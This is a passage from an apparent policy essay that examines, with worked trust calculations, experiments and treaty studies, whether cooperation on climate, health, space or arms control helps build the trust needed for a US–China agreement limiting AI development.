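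Kydd only partly agrees with the common advice to begin with easy subjects. He would also start small, but an agreement so easy that anyone would sign it builds almost no trust. American compliance with the Montreal Protocol is an example, because it benefited the United States whatever other countries did.

Wheeler (2008), following the philosopher Martin Hollis, doubts that Kydd is describing trust. He argues that trust requires people who sometimes give up a profitable chance to exploit others, which a purely self-interested actor can never do. This objection matters less for an arms agreement than it might seem, because a government deciding whether to hold back its AI programme needs a good prediction of what its rival will do, whether or not that prediction counts as trust.

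### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much each step of the argument matters. Suppose a government puts the probability that its rival is trustworthy at 0.40. The rival then joins a cheap agreement, perhaps one to publish data that it already collects. A trustworthy state would join with probability 0.95 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.80. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new level of trust:

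(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.38 / 0.86 ≈ 0.44

Trust has hardly moved, because nearly everyone would have joined. Now suppose the agreement is costly, perhaps one to destroy a class of weapons, and the two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.20:

(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

So far this is only trust in the field of the first agreement. Suppose the government's trust on AI also starts at 0.40. It thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the first field is informative, meaning that a state is trustworthy on AI if and only if it is trustworthy there. Otherwise, conduct in the first field tells it nothing about AI. Its new trust on AI is the weighted average of the two cases:

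- after the cheap agreement, 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.7 × 0.40 ≈ 0.41;
- after the costly agreement, 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.40 ≈ 0.51.

If states have a separate reputation for each kind of agreement, as Downs and Jones argue, then 0.3 is too high for many pairs of fields and perhaps too low for a few.

The government then has to decide whether to limit its own AI development. Suppose mutual restraint is worth +3 to it, restraint while the other side cheats is worth −5, and racing is worth 0. If *p* is its trust on AI, restraint is worthwhile when 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 0, that is, when *p* is above 0.625.

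| | No earlier agreement | Cheap agreement | Costly agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the first field | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Trust on AI | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Enough for restraint without verification (0.625)? | No | No | No |
| Enough for restraint with good verification (0.25)? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agreement that required sacrifices greatly increased trust within its own field, enough to justify restraint there if the payoffs were the same as in AI. Most of that increase did not carry over to AI.

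No number of agreements in the first field would raise the government's trust on AI to 0.625. Six agreements that are easy to keep would take trust past that level within the first field, provided that each was separate evidence. But even if the government became certain that its rival was trustworthy in that field, its trust on AI would reach only 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.58. To get further, it would need evidence from a field closer to AI, or from AI itself.

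Agreements that are easy to join can also do more harm than good. If the rival refuses to join one, trust in that field falls from 0.40 to 0.14, because a trustworthy state would almost certainly have joined. Promoting an easy agreement to build trust is therefore risky, since the possible loss of trust is much larger than the possible gain.

### What verification changes

Verification lowers the trust that restraint requires. Inspectors can detect cheating early enough for the government to restart its own programme before it falls far behind, even though they can't make the rival honest. Suppose this cuts the loss from being cheated from −5 to −1. Restraint is then worthwhile when 3*p* − (1 − *p*) is greater than 0, so *p* only needs to be above 0.25. The government's original trust of 0.40 is already enough, before the rival has signed anything. Without inspections, no amount of good behaviour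 in the other field could make restraint worthwhile in this example.

Trust that carries over from other fields can still help, because it lets a government accept weaker verification. With trust of 0.40, restraint makes sense only if inspections cut the loss from 5 to below 2. With trust of 0.51, cutting the loss to about 3 is enough. Negotiators might then settle for less frequent visits or leave some sites out, which could matter a lot if inspections are the hardest part of the deal. This is probably the strongest argument for building trust in other fields, though that trust can't replace verification of AI.

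Inspections also give the rival less reason to cheat, since it expects to get caught. This makes an agreement safer but slows the growth of trust, because an untrustworthy state will comply as well. Suppose that, in the costly agreement, inspections raise the probability that an untrustworthy state complies from 0.20 to 0.80. A record of compliance then raises trust from 0.40 to only 0.43. It is therefore not very surprising that Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missile sites for many years without coming to trust each other. A state's decision to admit inspectors may reveal more about its intentions than its compliance once they arrive, because a state that plans to cheat has the most to fear from them.

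The exact figures are uncertain because nobody has measured the probability that conduct on climate or health is informative about AI, and 0.3 may well be too high. The thresholds also depend on the payoffs. If racing while the rival held back were worth +1 instead of 0, restraint without verification would require trust of 0.71. Whatever the exact figures, good conduct in one field builds less trust in another field than in its own, and better verification of AI directly reduces how much trust a government needs.

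### How people behave in Kydd's game

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. They paired the players at random and made each one "benign" or "hostile" by setting what they would earn:

| Outcome in the second round | Benign player earns | Hostile player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
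| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | $0 | $0 |

Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. They first played a round for stakes that ranged from a fifth of these amounts to double them. Each player then saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type and said how confident they were in the guess. Then they played the second round.

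The results support Kydd's idea of how signals work. Pairs of benign players cooperated in the second round most often after a first round with intermediate stakes. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest, and nearly 85% when they were highest. The players noticed the difference, and their trust rose more after a partner took a bigger risk.

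But people cooperated much less than Kydd's theory predicts, even though Yoder and Haynes had deliberately made the conditions favourable. In 14 of their 18 combinations of stakes and initial trust, the theory predicts that every pair of benign players will end up cooperating. Where initial trust was low, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even with intermediate stakes. Kydd had argued that initial mistrust need not prevent two trustworthy states from reassuring each other, but in this experiment it often did.

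Students playing for a dollar only roughly represent foreign ministries. Governments have intelligence agencies and years to think, which might help them read signals better, but they also have far more to lose and face domestic opponents who will call concessions naive. More importantly for AI, the experiment made learning easy, because both rounds were the same game with the same partner, whose type did not change. Many players failed to build trust even though they did not have to work out whether a partner's behaviour in a vaccine negotiation predicts its behaviour on computer chips.

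### Signals from outside the field

There is evidence that observers draw conclusions about foreign policy from behaviour that has nothing directly to do with it. Goldfien and Joseph, in *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, examine leaders' reputations for resolve, meaning their willingness to bear the costs of a confrontation. In their model, a leader's choices at home can affect this reputation as much as fighting in an earlier international crisis does. This requires two conditions:

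- the costs of the domestic choice resemble the costs of war;
- the leader cares a lot about the choice, compared with foreign policy.

One example is President Reagan's decision in August 1981 to fire 11,345 striking air traffic controllers. A leader willing to accept the consequences of the firings might also be willing to accept those of a crisis abroad. Survey experiments support the idea that such choices affect reputations.

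Resolve is different from trustworthiness, since a resolute leader may be willing to break a treaty. But the two conditions seem to apply to trust as well, and most health and climate agreements meet them poorly. Reporting an outbreak is a very different sacrifice from stopping an AI programme that the armed forces want, and few leaders have staked much on a pandemic agreement.

Actions at home can signal trustworthiness with less risk because a rival often can't exploit them. The first step in Kydd's model is dangerous because the other side may take advantage of it. For example, a country that cuts its missiles is worse off if its rival keeps building them. But the gain or loss from releasing political prisoners is about the same whatever the rival does, so a country can release them without trusting its rival. Between 1985 and 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile,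 made it easier for Soviet Jews to emigrate, and began to open up the Soviet political system. Western governments came to trust Soviet intentions more. These first steps were revolutionary by Soviet standards, and Gorbachev could take them because the West had no easy way to turn them against him.

Some climate and health policies share this advantage. A government that closes coal power stations bears roughly the same cost whatever its rival does, and gives the rival no military opening. This is a reason to start with such subjects when two governments deeply distrust each other.

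However, the action also has to be related to the conduct that worries the other side. American officials took the Soviet reforms as evidence about foreign policy because they believed that a government that treated its own people better would be less dangerous abroad. There is no obvious reason of this kind to think that a government that closes coal plants is less likely to train a dangerous model in secret. The rules that a government imposes on its own AI companies would be more relevant, and some would also be hard for a rival to exploit. A duty to test models for dangerous abilities, for instance, protects a country's own citizens even if its rival has no such duty. But a rival could exploit a limit on how capable models may become by using the time to get ahead.

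### Whether one agreement leads to another

*Network Dynamics and the Evolution of International Cooperation* (Kinne 2013), the largest relevant study of real treaties, examines the network formed by 1,709 agreements between pairs of countries from the Second World War to 1980. The agreements covered commodity trade, military matters other than alliances, science, and fisheries. Kinne's statistical model simulates governments adding agreements one at a time, each choosing the partners that suit it best. It then adjusts the importance of each influence on those choices until the simulated networks resemble the real ones. The model also accounts for distance, trade, alliances, wealth, military power and shared membership of international organisations.

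Kinne found that countries tend to sign agreements with the partners of their partners. If two countries both had a recent agreement with the same third country, they were 73% more likely to sign one with each other. With five shared partners, they were about 15 times as likely. When he analysed the fields separately, the increase from a single shared partner ranged from 75% for commodities to nearly 300% for fisheries.

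One of his explanations is close to Kydd's. When a country signs an agreement with a state you know well, you learn that a government with familiar standards judged it worth the risk. His example among rivals is the 1958 cultural exchange agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments had failed to agree on exchanges in 1955, partly because each suspected the other's motives. Over the next two years the Soviet Union signed exchange agreements with Belgium, Norway, France and Britain, which suggested to Washington that its allies found Nikita Khrushchev's government reliable enough on this subject. Washington could also see from these agreements what terms Moscow would accept.

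If this is right, a government can learn from agreements it has no part in, as long as it knows one of the parties well. American officials, for example, might judge China partly by its record with Britain or Japan.

Kinne also offers an explanation that doesn't involve trust. In 2000 a new fisheries agreement limited China to 600 vessels in Japanese waters, when it had asked for 4,000. Chinese crews moved into waters that South Korea fished, and soon caught more there than the Koreans did. South Korea demanded faster talks, and its agreement with China took effect in 2001. The first agreement led to the second by creating a problem that the second had to solve, much as Haas would have predicted. Kinne's effect is strongest in fisheries.

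The biggest limitation for the claim about AI is that he looked at each field separately or at all four combined, which doesn't show whether a science agreement makes a military one more likely. He also counted the agreements countries signed, not whether they kept them, so the study is about willingness to cooperate more than good conduct.

Later research with the same type of model does separate the fields, covering two kinds of bilateral treaty from 1990 to 2010. Defence cooperation agreements provide for activities such as joint exercises, arms sales and military research. Investment treaties protect companies that invest in the other country. If cooperation builds trust that carries over between fields, signing each kind of treaty should make two states more likely to sign the other.

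Two countries with an investment treaty were about 95% more likely to sign a defence agreement than two countries without one. But governments were about 21% less likely to sign an investment treaty with a country that was already a defence partner. The positive effect is larger, so the results still give some support to the idea that cooperation in one field encourages it in another. But they count against the idea that trust carries over freely between fields, because trust between the same two governments should have helped in both directions.

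The likely explanation is that governments want different things from the two kinds of treaty. In defence, they look for groups of like-minded partners who can all work together. In investment, rich countries look for partners that will accept their terms and not interfere with their companies. A country with many defence partners has more bargaining power and more commitments that could interfere with business, so it is a less attractive host for investment. The data fit this explanation. A country with 38 defence agreements (about as many as Argentina) was about 75% less likely to be chosen for an investment treaty than one with 8 (about as many as Ecuador). Having many investment treaties did not make a country more or less popular as a defence partner. But two countries that had investment treaties with the same third countries were more likely to sign a defence agreement, perhaps because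 this showed that their foreign policies were compatible.

These figures come from observational data on treaties, so good relations could still account for part of the 95% despite controls for trade, alliances and UN voting. Most defence agreements also help the armed forces of countries that are friendly, or at least not rivals, do more together, whereas an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to limit what two rivals do. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that cooperation in one field necessarily helps in another. The effect depends on which fields are involved, which one the governments cooperate in first, and what each government wants from them.

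### Environmental cooperation between rivals

Research on environmental cooperation is closer to the case of the United States and China because it covers countries that are hostile to each other. Supporters of "environmental peacemaking" argue that rivals can start with shared problems where both can gain, such as rivers and wildlife, and build trust that improves the whole relationship.

Ide (2018), in *Does environmental peacemaking between states work?*, found that rival states that had signed an agreement on water or conservation were significantly more likely to reconcile in the following five years. He counted agreements that provided for actual exchange and cooperation and usually had no more than four members. The statistical analysis covers 3,164 observations from 1946 to 2010, each for one pair of rival states in one year. He then compared 20 cases to see which combinations of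 conditions went with success, and studied six in more detail.

Ide attaches important conditions to this result in *Environmental Peacemaking and Environmental Peacebuilding in International Politics*, a later summary of his research. He explains that environmental agreements can speed up a reconciliation or make it harder to reverse, but have no effect if it has not already started. They are usually not its most important cause. They work best when both countries are politically stable, pay a lot of attention to the environment, and have cooperated on it before.

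Ide's research supports the view that environmental cooperation helps rivals improve their relations further once those relations have begun to improve for other reasons. Many people hope instead that rivals who can't agree on security will improve their relations by cooperating on the climate first.

*International water cooperation and environmental peacemaking* (Ide and Detges, 2018) measured cooperation between countries that shared a river basin from 1956 to 2006. Because a treaty may exist only on paper, the study counted friendly interactions over water, such as scientific exchanges and economic support. It compared these with a five-step scale of relations, from severe rivalry to a community in which war is unthinkable. Pairs of countries with more friendly interactions over the previous ten years were more likely to move up the scale. For pairs in intense conflict, the association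 was still positive but not statistically significant. Major changes in the international system, such as the end of the Cold War, and a transition to democracy in both countries seemed to matter more.

Good relations could again have caused both the cooperation and the later improvement. In *International Water Cooperation Opens the Door to Peacemaking*, Detges and Ide (2019) accept that water cooperation may be a sign that governments already want better relations, since water is one of the easier subjects to agree on. They think it is probably partly a sign of that wish and partly a cause of better relations. That seems reasonable, but the statistics can't show how much it is of each.

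Israel and Jordan coordinated over water in the 1980s, when they were still formally at war. In the peace talks of the 1990s, negotiators repeatedly turned to water when they were stuck on other subjects, which helped keep the talks going. The earlier contacts became useful only once the political climate had changed. Turkey and Syria took up joint water projects, including a "Friendship Dam" on the Orontes river, after their leaders decided in the early 2000s to improve relations. Academics and campaigners who had worked on water for years helped the process. The process collapsed when the Syrian civil war began in 2011, despite ten years of cooperation over water.

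Other researchers have looked at some of the same places and found little effect on wider relations. Some argue that technical cooperation hides the political causes of a conflict and creates new tensions. *The impact of environmental cooperation on peacemaking* (2018), Ide's review of this literature, also covers research on "disaster diplomacy", the idea that earthquakes and floods may bring enemies together. He concludes that cooperation can help make peace by building trust and creating new institutions, but that it often achieves only an absence of violence, and that strong tensions between the two sides can prevent even this.

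The newest evidence is mostly about civil wars. Böhmelt and Bakaki (2026), in *Peace treaties’ environmental provisions and conflict recurrence*, analysed more than 1,000 peace agreements reached since the end of the Cold War and found that fighting was less likely to resume after agreements with environmental clauses. Their examples include Aceh in Indonesia and Colombia, and such agreements are unlike a treaty between two states that are not fighting. Agreements with environmental clauses may also be more thorough about other matters, such as disarmament, which could explain some of the result. Böhmelt and Bakaki use a statistical method meant to correct for the fact that negotiators don't add these clauses at random, but fighting resumed in only 85 of the 1,258 cases, a small number to learn from. They know of only two earlier comparative studies of the subject, and Ide was an author of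 both. The evidence that environmental cooperation improves relations is therefore encouraging, but it rests on very few studies.

### Great powers and a military technology

No study has tested whether cooperation on health or climate makes rivals more willing to limit a military technology. The closest studies measure whether relations improved in general or whether countries signed another agreement. A government might reconcile with a neighbour, or sign a defence agreement with a friend, and still refuse to limit its most important weapons. The environmental studies among them also concern countries that share a river or a nature reserve, and the United States and China share neither.

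If Ide's conditions do apply to great powers, the state of the relationship matters more than the subject of the first agreement. Joint work on climate or disease might help an improvement in relations last, but during acute hostility it would probably do nothing for AI agreements, although it might still be worthwhile for its own sake. Relations between Washington and Beijing have shifted between improvement and acute hostility several times in the past twenty years, which makes it difficult to plan around either.

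Another difficulty is that the effects of environmental cooperation were most likely to appear five to ten years after it began. On that schedule, a programme that started today would improve relations between 2031 and 2036. Two countries that share a river can wait that long, but by then AI could be completely different, and the most important decisions about it may already have been made.

Military technology also raises the level of trust a government needs. In the worked example, the loss from being cheated was 5. If a government believed its rival could gain a decisive military advantage by cheating on an AI agreement, that loss might be 20, and restraint without verification would then require trust of 0.87. Very few rivals have ever trusted each other that much. As the stakes rise, it matters less whether cooperation elsewhere has raised trust from 0.40 to 0.41 or to 0.51, and an agreement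 depends more on inspections.

Good conduct in a field closer to AI would be stronger evidence. For an agreement on strategic weapons, the probability that the first field is informative might be 0.8 instead of 0.3. An agreement that an untrustworthy state would find hard to keep would then raise trust on AI to 0.68, above the original threshold of 0.625, while an easy one would raise it to only 0.43. An agreement therefore needs to be both hard for an untrustworthy state to keep and closely related to AI.

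Few of the agreements that people put forward as preparation for AI both require real sacrifice from states and relate closely to AI. The Pandemic Agreement has no enforcement and the Paris Agreement lets states choose their own targets, so both require little sacrifice, and both are remote from AI. A deal on notifying missile launches would be much closer to AI, but it would also require little sacrifice, because a state could announce every test and still cheat on everything else. The 1987 missile treaty between Washington and Moscow required real sacrifice and would have been closely related to AI, but it relied on inspections more than on trust.

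## Whether a breakdown in one field spreads to others

The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned. Many of the agreements that people recommend as groundwork for AI agreements could end similarly. If keeping an agreement makes cooperation on AI more likely, breaking one may make it less likely, so any estimate of the benefit should include this risk.

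A failure can spread because it changes how much governments trust each other. In the earlier worked example, a government's trust on AI rose from 0.40 to 0.51 when its rival joined a demanding agreement in another field. Suppose instead that the rival backs out, which a trustworthy state would do with probability 0.10 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.80. Trust in that field falls to 0.04 / 0.52 ≈ 0.08, and trust on AI falls to 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.7 × 0.40 ≈ 0.30. That is still above the 0.25 needed for the government to accept limits on AI with good verification, but it would need stricter inspections than before.

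Issue linkage, which means making cooperation in one field depend on conduct in another, can spread a failure without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose climate talks are worth 2 units to one government and 5 to its rival. If the rival does something provocative elsewhere, the first government can suspend the talks, losing 2 units while the rival loses 5. Suspension is a more effective punishment the more the rival values the talks, so a government that publicizes how much it values a dialogue also reveals how much losing it would hurt.

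A government that withholds talks as leverage can restart them whenever it likes, while lost trust may take years to return.

### What happens after a state leaves a treaty

The political scientist Averell Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, measured the damage using the UN's public register of treaties. The register lists 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. It also lists 572 cases in that period of a state leaving a treaty while the other members stayed in. One exit tends to encourage others, so Schmidt analysed only the 222 exits that were the first from their treaty.

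Schmidt counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties other states joined in the years around each exit. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already ratified. Schmidt then compared fellow members of the abandoned treaty with similar states outside it. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members, so a worldwide decline in treaty-making would cancel out. In Schmidt's illustration, two members fall from an average of 1.5 treaties to 0.5, while four non-members fall from an average of 1 to 0.5. The members' average falls by 0.5 more, so the estimated effect is half a treaty fewer per member.

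In the real data, a treaty's remaining members joined 7.9% fewer treaties with the leaver over the seven years after its exit than they otherwise would have. For a typical treaty with about 25 members, that means 339 ratifications instead of 368. Non-members did not change their behaviour significantly, even though withdrawals are public.

Relations could have soured first and caused both the exit and the fall in new treaties. Schmidt tested this by treating each exit as if it had happened two years earlier. If relations had already been getting worse, members should have been joining fewer treaties by then, but overall they weren't. The states that left did lose interest in treaties generally, but they didn't avoid their former partners more than they avoided other states.

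Schmidt tested whether the damage spreads across fields by grouping treaty exits by how directly they hurt the other members. Leaving an economic or security treaty immediately deprives partners of something, such as access to a market. The harm from leaving an environmental or human rights treaty is spread thinly or falls mostly on the leaver's own citizens. Both kinds of exit reduced later cooperation within the same group of fields. Exits from economic and security treaties also clearly reduced environmental and human rights cooperation, while exits from environmental and human rights treaties had a much weaker effect on economic and security cooperation.

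The evidence on this point is thinner than the evidence for the main result. Only 9 of the 222 exits were from security treaties, against 121 from economic ones, so the finding is mostly about economic treaties. When Schmidt removed treaties that belonged to both groups, the effects across fields shrank. The register also omits states that stop complying without formally leaving, and the study excludes agreements between two states, which is the form a first AI agreement between the United States and China would probably take.

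Exits had larger effects when a major power left, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when the exit was from an international organisation. Schmidt argues that this is because prominent exits draw the remaining members into a public quarrel. In March 1966 de Gaulle announced that France would leave NATO's agreement on troops stationed in one another's countries. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, responded to his demand that American soldiers leave by asking if that included the dead ones in military cemeteries. President Johnson ordered officials not to retaliate, but some senior Americans and West Germans still sought tougher terms from France. Outside NATO, Schmidt found no public criticism from Japan, and the Soviet ambassador offered France an alliance.

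By 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death, NATO members were again joining treaties with France at the old rate. That was unusually quick, since on average members were still joining fewer treaties with a country ten years after it left.

Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, finds that when a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members adopt more reforms to keep it working. But reforms become rarer in similar treaties with comparable memberships, because damaged relations hold up those negotiations, and this decrease is larger than the increase in the original treaty. An American exit from a health treaty might therefore speed up changes to that treaty while slowing down other talks among the same governments.

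### What withdrawals imply about positive spillover

Schmidt argues that states learn about each other mainly from direct experience. If this also applies to agreements that states keep, a treaty builds trust mainly among its own members. That is hard to reconcile with Kinne's finding that countries tend to sign agreements with the partners of their partners. Both could be right if a partner's agreement with a third country mostly shows which terms are acceptable, and gives little evidence of whether that country will stay in an agreement.

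The results by field are more discouraging for people who work on climate. If the collapse of an environmental agreement does little harm to security cooperation, the success of one probably doesn't help it much either. By the same reasoning, trade and arms control are better candidates for building trust that carries over to AI agreements, as Downs and Jones would also expect. This evidence is only indirect, though, because nobody has measured the benefits of joining a treaty the way Schmidt measured the harm from leaving one.

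Even a small benefit from joining a treaty could disappear if the state is likely to leave. For example, if joining raised the chance of a later AI agreement by 1 percentage point when the state stayed in, but lowered it by 4 points when the state left, joining would help only if the chance of leaving were below 20%. This is no problem for most countries, since Schmidt's data contain fewer than one unilateral exit per hundred ratifications. The United States, however, has left the Paris Agreement twice and is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, for the third time at the end of December 2026.

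### Climate, nuclear weapons and Taiwan

The Biden administration tried to keep climate cooperation with China separate from other disputes, an approach known as compartmentalisation. Jonathan Pershing, an adviser to the US climate envoy John Kerry, told American lawmakers in July 2021 that climate and human rights could be separated, according to CNN (2021). The talks had avoided subjects such as reports of forced labour in the production of Chinese solar panels.

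China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, rejected this approach in talks with Kerry on 1 September. He said the Americans wanted climate to be an "oasis", but an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later become desert too. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), he also asks Washington to stop treating China as a threat and to respond to lists of Chinese demands. Shi's newspaper column from that month, *Climate crisis*, describes Kerry as cornered. Beijing saw climate as part of a grand bargain, but Kerry had a limited remit and his government refused to trade concessions for progress on climate.

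Despite Wang's warning, the two countries issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow that November. China broke off some cooperation in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. On 5 August Beijing announced eight measures, listed in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled three sets of military talks, including meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal immigrants.

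This was linkage, not a loss of trust in American climate policy, because Washington had not broken a promise in any of these fields. Beijing chose subjects that Washington cared about but left trade alone. Trade was by far the largest part of the relationship, and stopping it would have hurt China too.

The climate talks resumed after Biden met Xi in November 2022, but the two leaders did not agree to restore military talks and cooperation on drugs until a year later. So the meetings meant to prevent accidents between the two armed forces stopped when an accident was most dangerous, and were among the last to resume. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. An AI hotline between the two governments could fail in the same way.

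Nuclear talks were the next to stop. In November 2023 American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on arms control in almost five years (The Spokesman-Review, *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*). On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry said it would hold off on another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the packages Washington had approved since the first round, including $300 million of spare parts for fighter aircraft and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, both in June. The State Department replied that China's decision undermined strategic stability and increased the risk of an arms race.

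The arms sales may not have been the only reason for the suspension. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, points out that both sides had left the November meeting disappointed. The Americans had hoped for more openness about China's arsenal, and a senior official complained that they had learned nothing new. The Chinese saw no sign that Washington would stop treating China as a strategic competitor. An unofficial meeting of experts in Shanghai four months later went no better, and one Chinese participant said he had "lost heart" after almost twenty years of such dialogues.

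Kulacki is probably right that Taiwan was only part of the reason Beijing suspended the talks. If so, they were convenient to give up because Beijing expected so little from them. The suspension also had limited effect on other cooperation. The two governments had begun talks on AI that May, and in November Biden and Xi still agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

### Why the space station survived

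Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a much worse shock than Pelosi's visit, yet American and Russian crews continued to run the International Space Station together. That July, NASA and the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, agreed to fly each other's crew members so that if one country's spacecraft can't fly, the other's can still bring someone who knows how to operate each part of the station.

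The two agencies extended the arrangement again in November 2026. NASA said the purpose was to keep the station operating safely, according to AiF's *«Роскосмос» и NASA продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026). The head of Roscosmos expects the flights to continue until the station retires, according to Sputnik's *美航空航天局计划将与俄航天集团的交叉飞行协议延长一年至一年半* (2026).

Several joint space projects ended within months of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but cooperation on the International Space Station continued. Roscosmos withdrew its staff from Europe's launch site in French Guiana and stopped supplying rocket engines to the United States. The European Space Agency abandoned a joint mission to Mars. The station's partners kept working together because they could not divide it. Russian modules and cargo ships provide much of the thrust that keeps it in orbit, while the American side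 provides a large share of the electricity. Either government would have endangered its own crew and investment by ending cooperation.

Russia's treatment of nuclear agreements in the same years is consistent with this explanation. In August 2022 it blocked American inspectors from returning to its sites under New START. In February 2023 it suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. But it promised to respect the limits on warheads until the treaty expired and to keep giving notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement.

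| Cooperation | What the government would lose by stopping | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| US–China climate talks (2022) | Meetings, but none of its own climate policy | China suspended them for about three months |
| US–China nuclear talks (2024) | A second round that promised little | China suspended them |
| New START inspections (2022–23) | Its own visits to American sites | Russia stopped them |
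| New START limits (2023) | A cap on American warheads | Russia promised to respect them |
| Notice of missile launches (2023) | Warning that an American launch is only a test | Russia continued it |
| International Space Station (2022) | A working station and the safety of its crew | Russia and the United States continued it |

In each case the government gave up what it could most easily do without. The cases are few and hand-picked, and it is a little too easy to judge in hindsight what a government would have missed. The inspections fit the pattern least well, since they were valuable to Russia too. Still, the comparison suggests that a dialogue on AI would be among the first things to go in a crisis. A system that both governments used every day, such as joint monitoring of large data centres, might last longer, but somebody has to build it first. The space station took years of funding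 and work before either side depended on it.

When officials keep disputes out of a project by treating it as purely technical, they probably also keep its goodwill from spreading to anything else. Americans and Russians have lived together on the International Space Station since 2000, but that cooperation prevented neither the war in Ukraine nor the end of New START. People who hope that climate or health work will improve the wider relationship have to accept that the relationship can also damage the work.

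### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

President Trump ordered the United States out of the WHO and the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Both exits took effect a year later, the WHO exit on 22 January 2026, according to Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026). On 7 January 2026 the White House also announced plans to leave 66 more bodies, including the 1992 UN climate convention. In Inside Climate News' *Climate Cooperation Will Suffer as the U.S. Disengages From International Commitments*, some legal experts say it could take months or years to establish whether the president can cut all these ties on his own.

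The list of 66 bodies makes the US withdrawal look larger than it is. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, note that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and that only a handful, including a study group on lead and zinc, are on the list. They counted 387 withdrawals from such organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. In about half of the cases, the country later rejoined.

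Nearly every government that would matter for an AI agreement belongs to the organizations and treaties that the United States has left. China, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India and Canada all belong to WHO, the Paris Agreement, the climate convention and UNESCO. The main exception is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips and belongs to none of the four. In Schmidt's terms, the United States has therefore broken with almost all of its possible AI partners at once.

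The leaver is a major power, the treaties have very large memberships, and WHO and UNESCO are organisations with their own charters. Schmidt found that each of these features was associated with larger effects. But leaving climate agreements had little effect on economic and security cooperation in the data, and governments would probably treat serious limits on AI as a security matter. Applying the 7.9% figure directly would be a mistake because it comes from comparing members with non-members, and these bodies have hardly any non-members. The data also stop in 2010, long before any government left so many bodies at once.

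Germany's environment minister called the American departure from the climate convention expected but disappointing, while the French and German presidents warned that American actions were speeding up the collapse of the post-war order. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that withdrawal damages a state's reputation as a reliable partner. That may well be true among member governments, but Schmidt's result for non-members suggests that the damage does not spread to everyone who hears about the withdrawal.

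Voters abroad seem to have reacted less. In a survey experiment in Argentina that Good Authority describes, people who read about the American exit from the Paris Agreement became slightly less concerned about the climate, but their support for the agreement and for international law did not meaningfully change. When they read that Argentina itself might leave, their support for international law and other agreements fell, mostly for human rights and security institutions. In the United States, Republican support for the Paris Agreement fell by 9.3 percentage points after Trump's announcement. A president who leaves one treaty may therefore make it harder to win domestic support for the next one, even if foreign governments are still willing to sign.

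### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Neither government broke a promise by letting it lapse, so its expiry is weaker evidence of who can be trusted than Russia's suspension of the treaty three years earlier. The only parties were the United States and Russia, and Russia is not one of the leading AI powers. The losses were mostly practical: shared data, agreed procedures, and a reason to train inspectors. The last inspections under the treaty took place in early 2020, so any effort to apply the inspectors' experience to AI would rely on people who have not done the job for more than six years.

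Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits temporarily. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Because Washington held out for the larger agreement, it ended up with no limits on any of the three countries.

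*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded that week, discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the US and Russia talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's source said there was no dialogue at all. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

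On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration on peace. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no date for the dialogue and made no commitments on arms control, and Putin himself said that the declaration set no ambitious goals (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Reuters, 2026).

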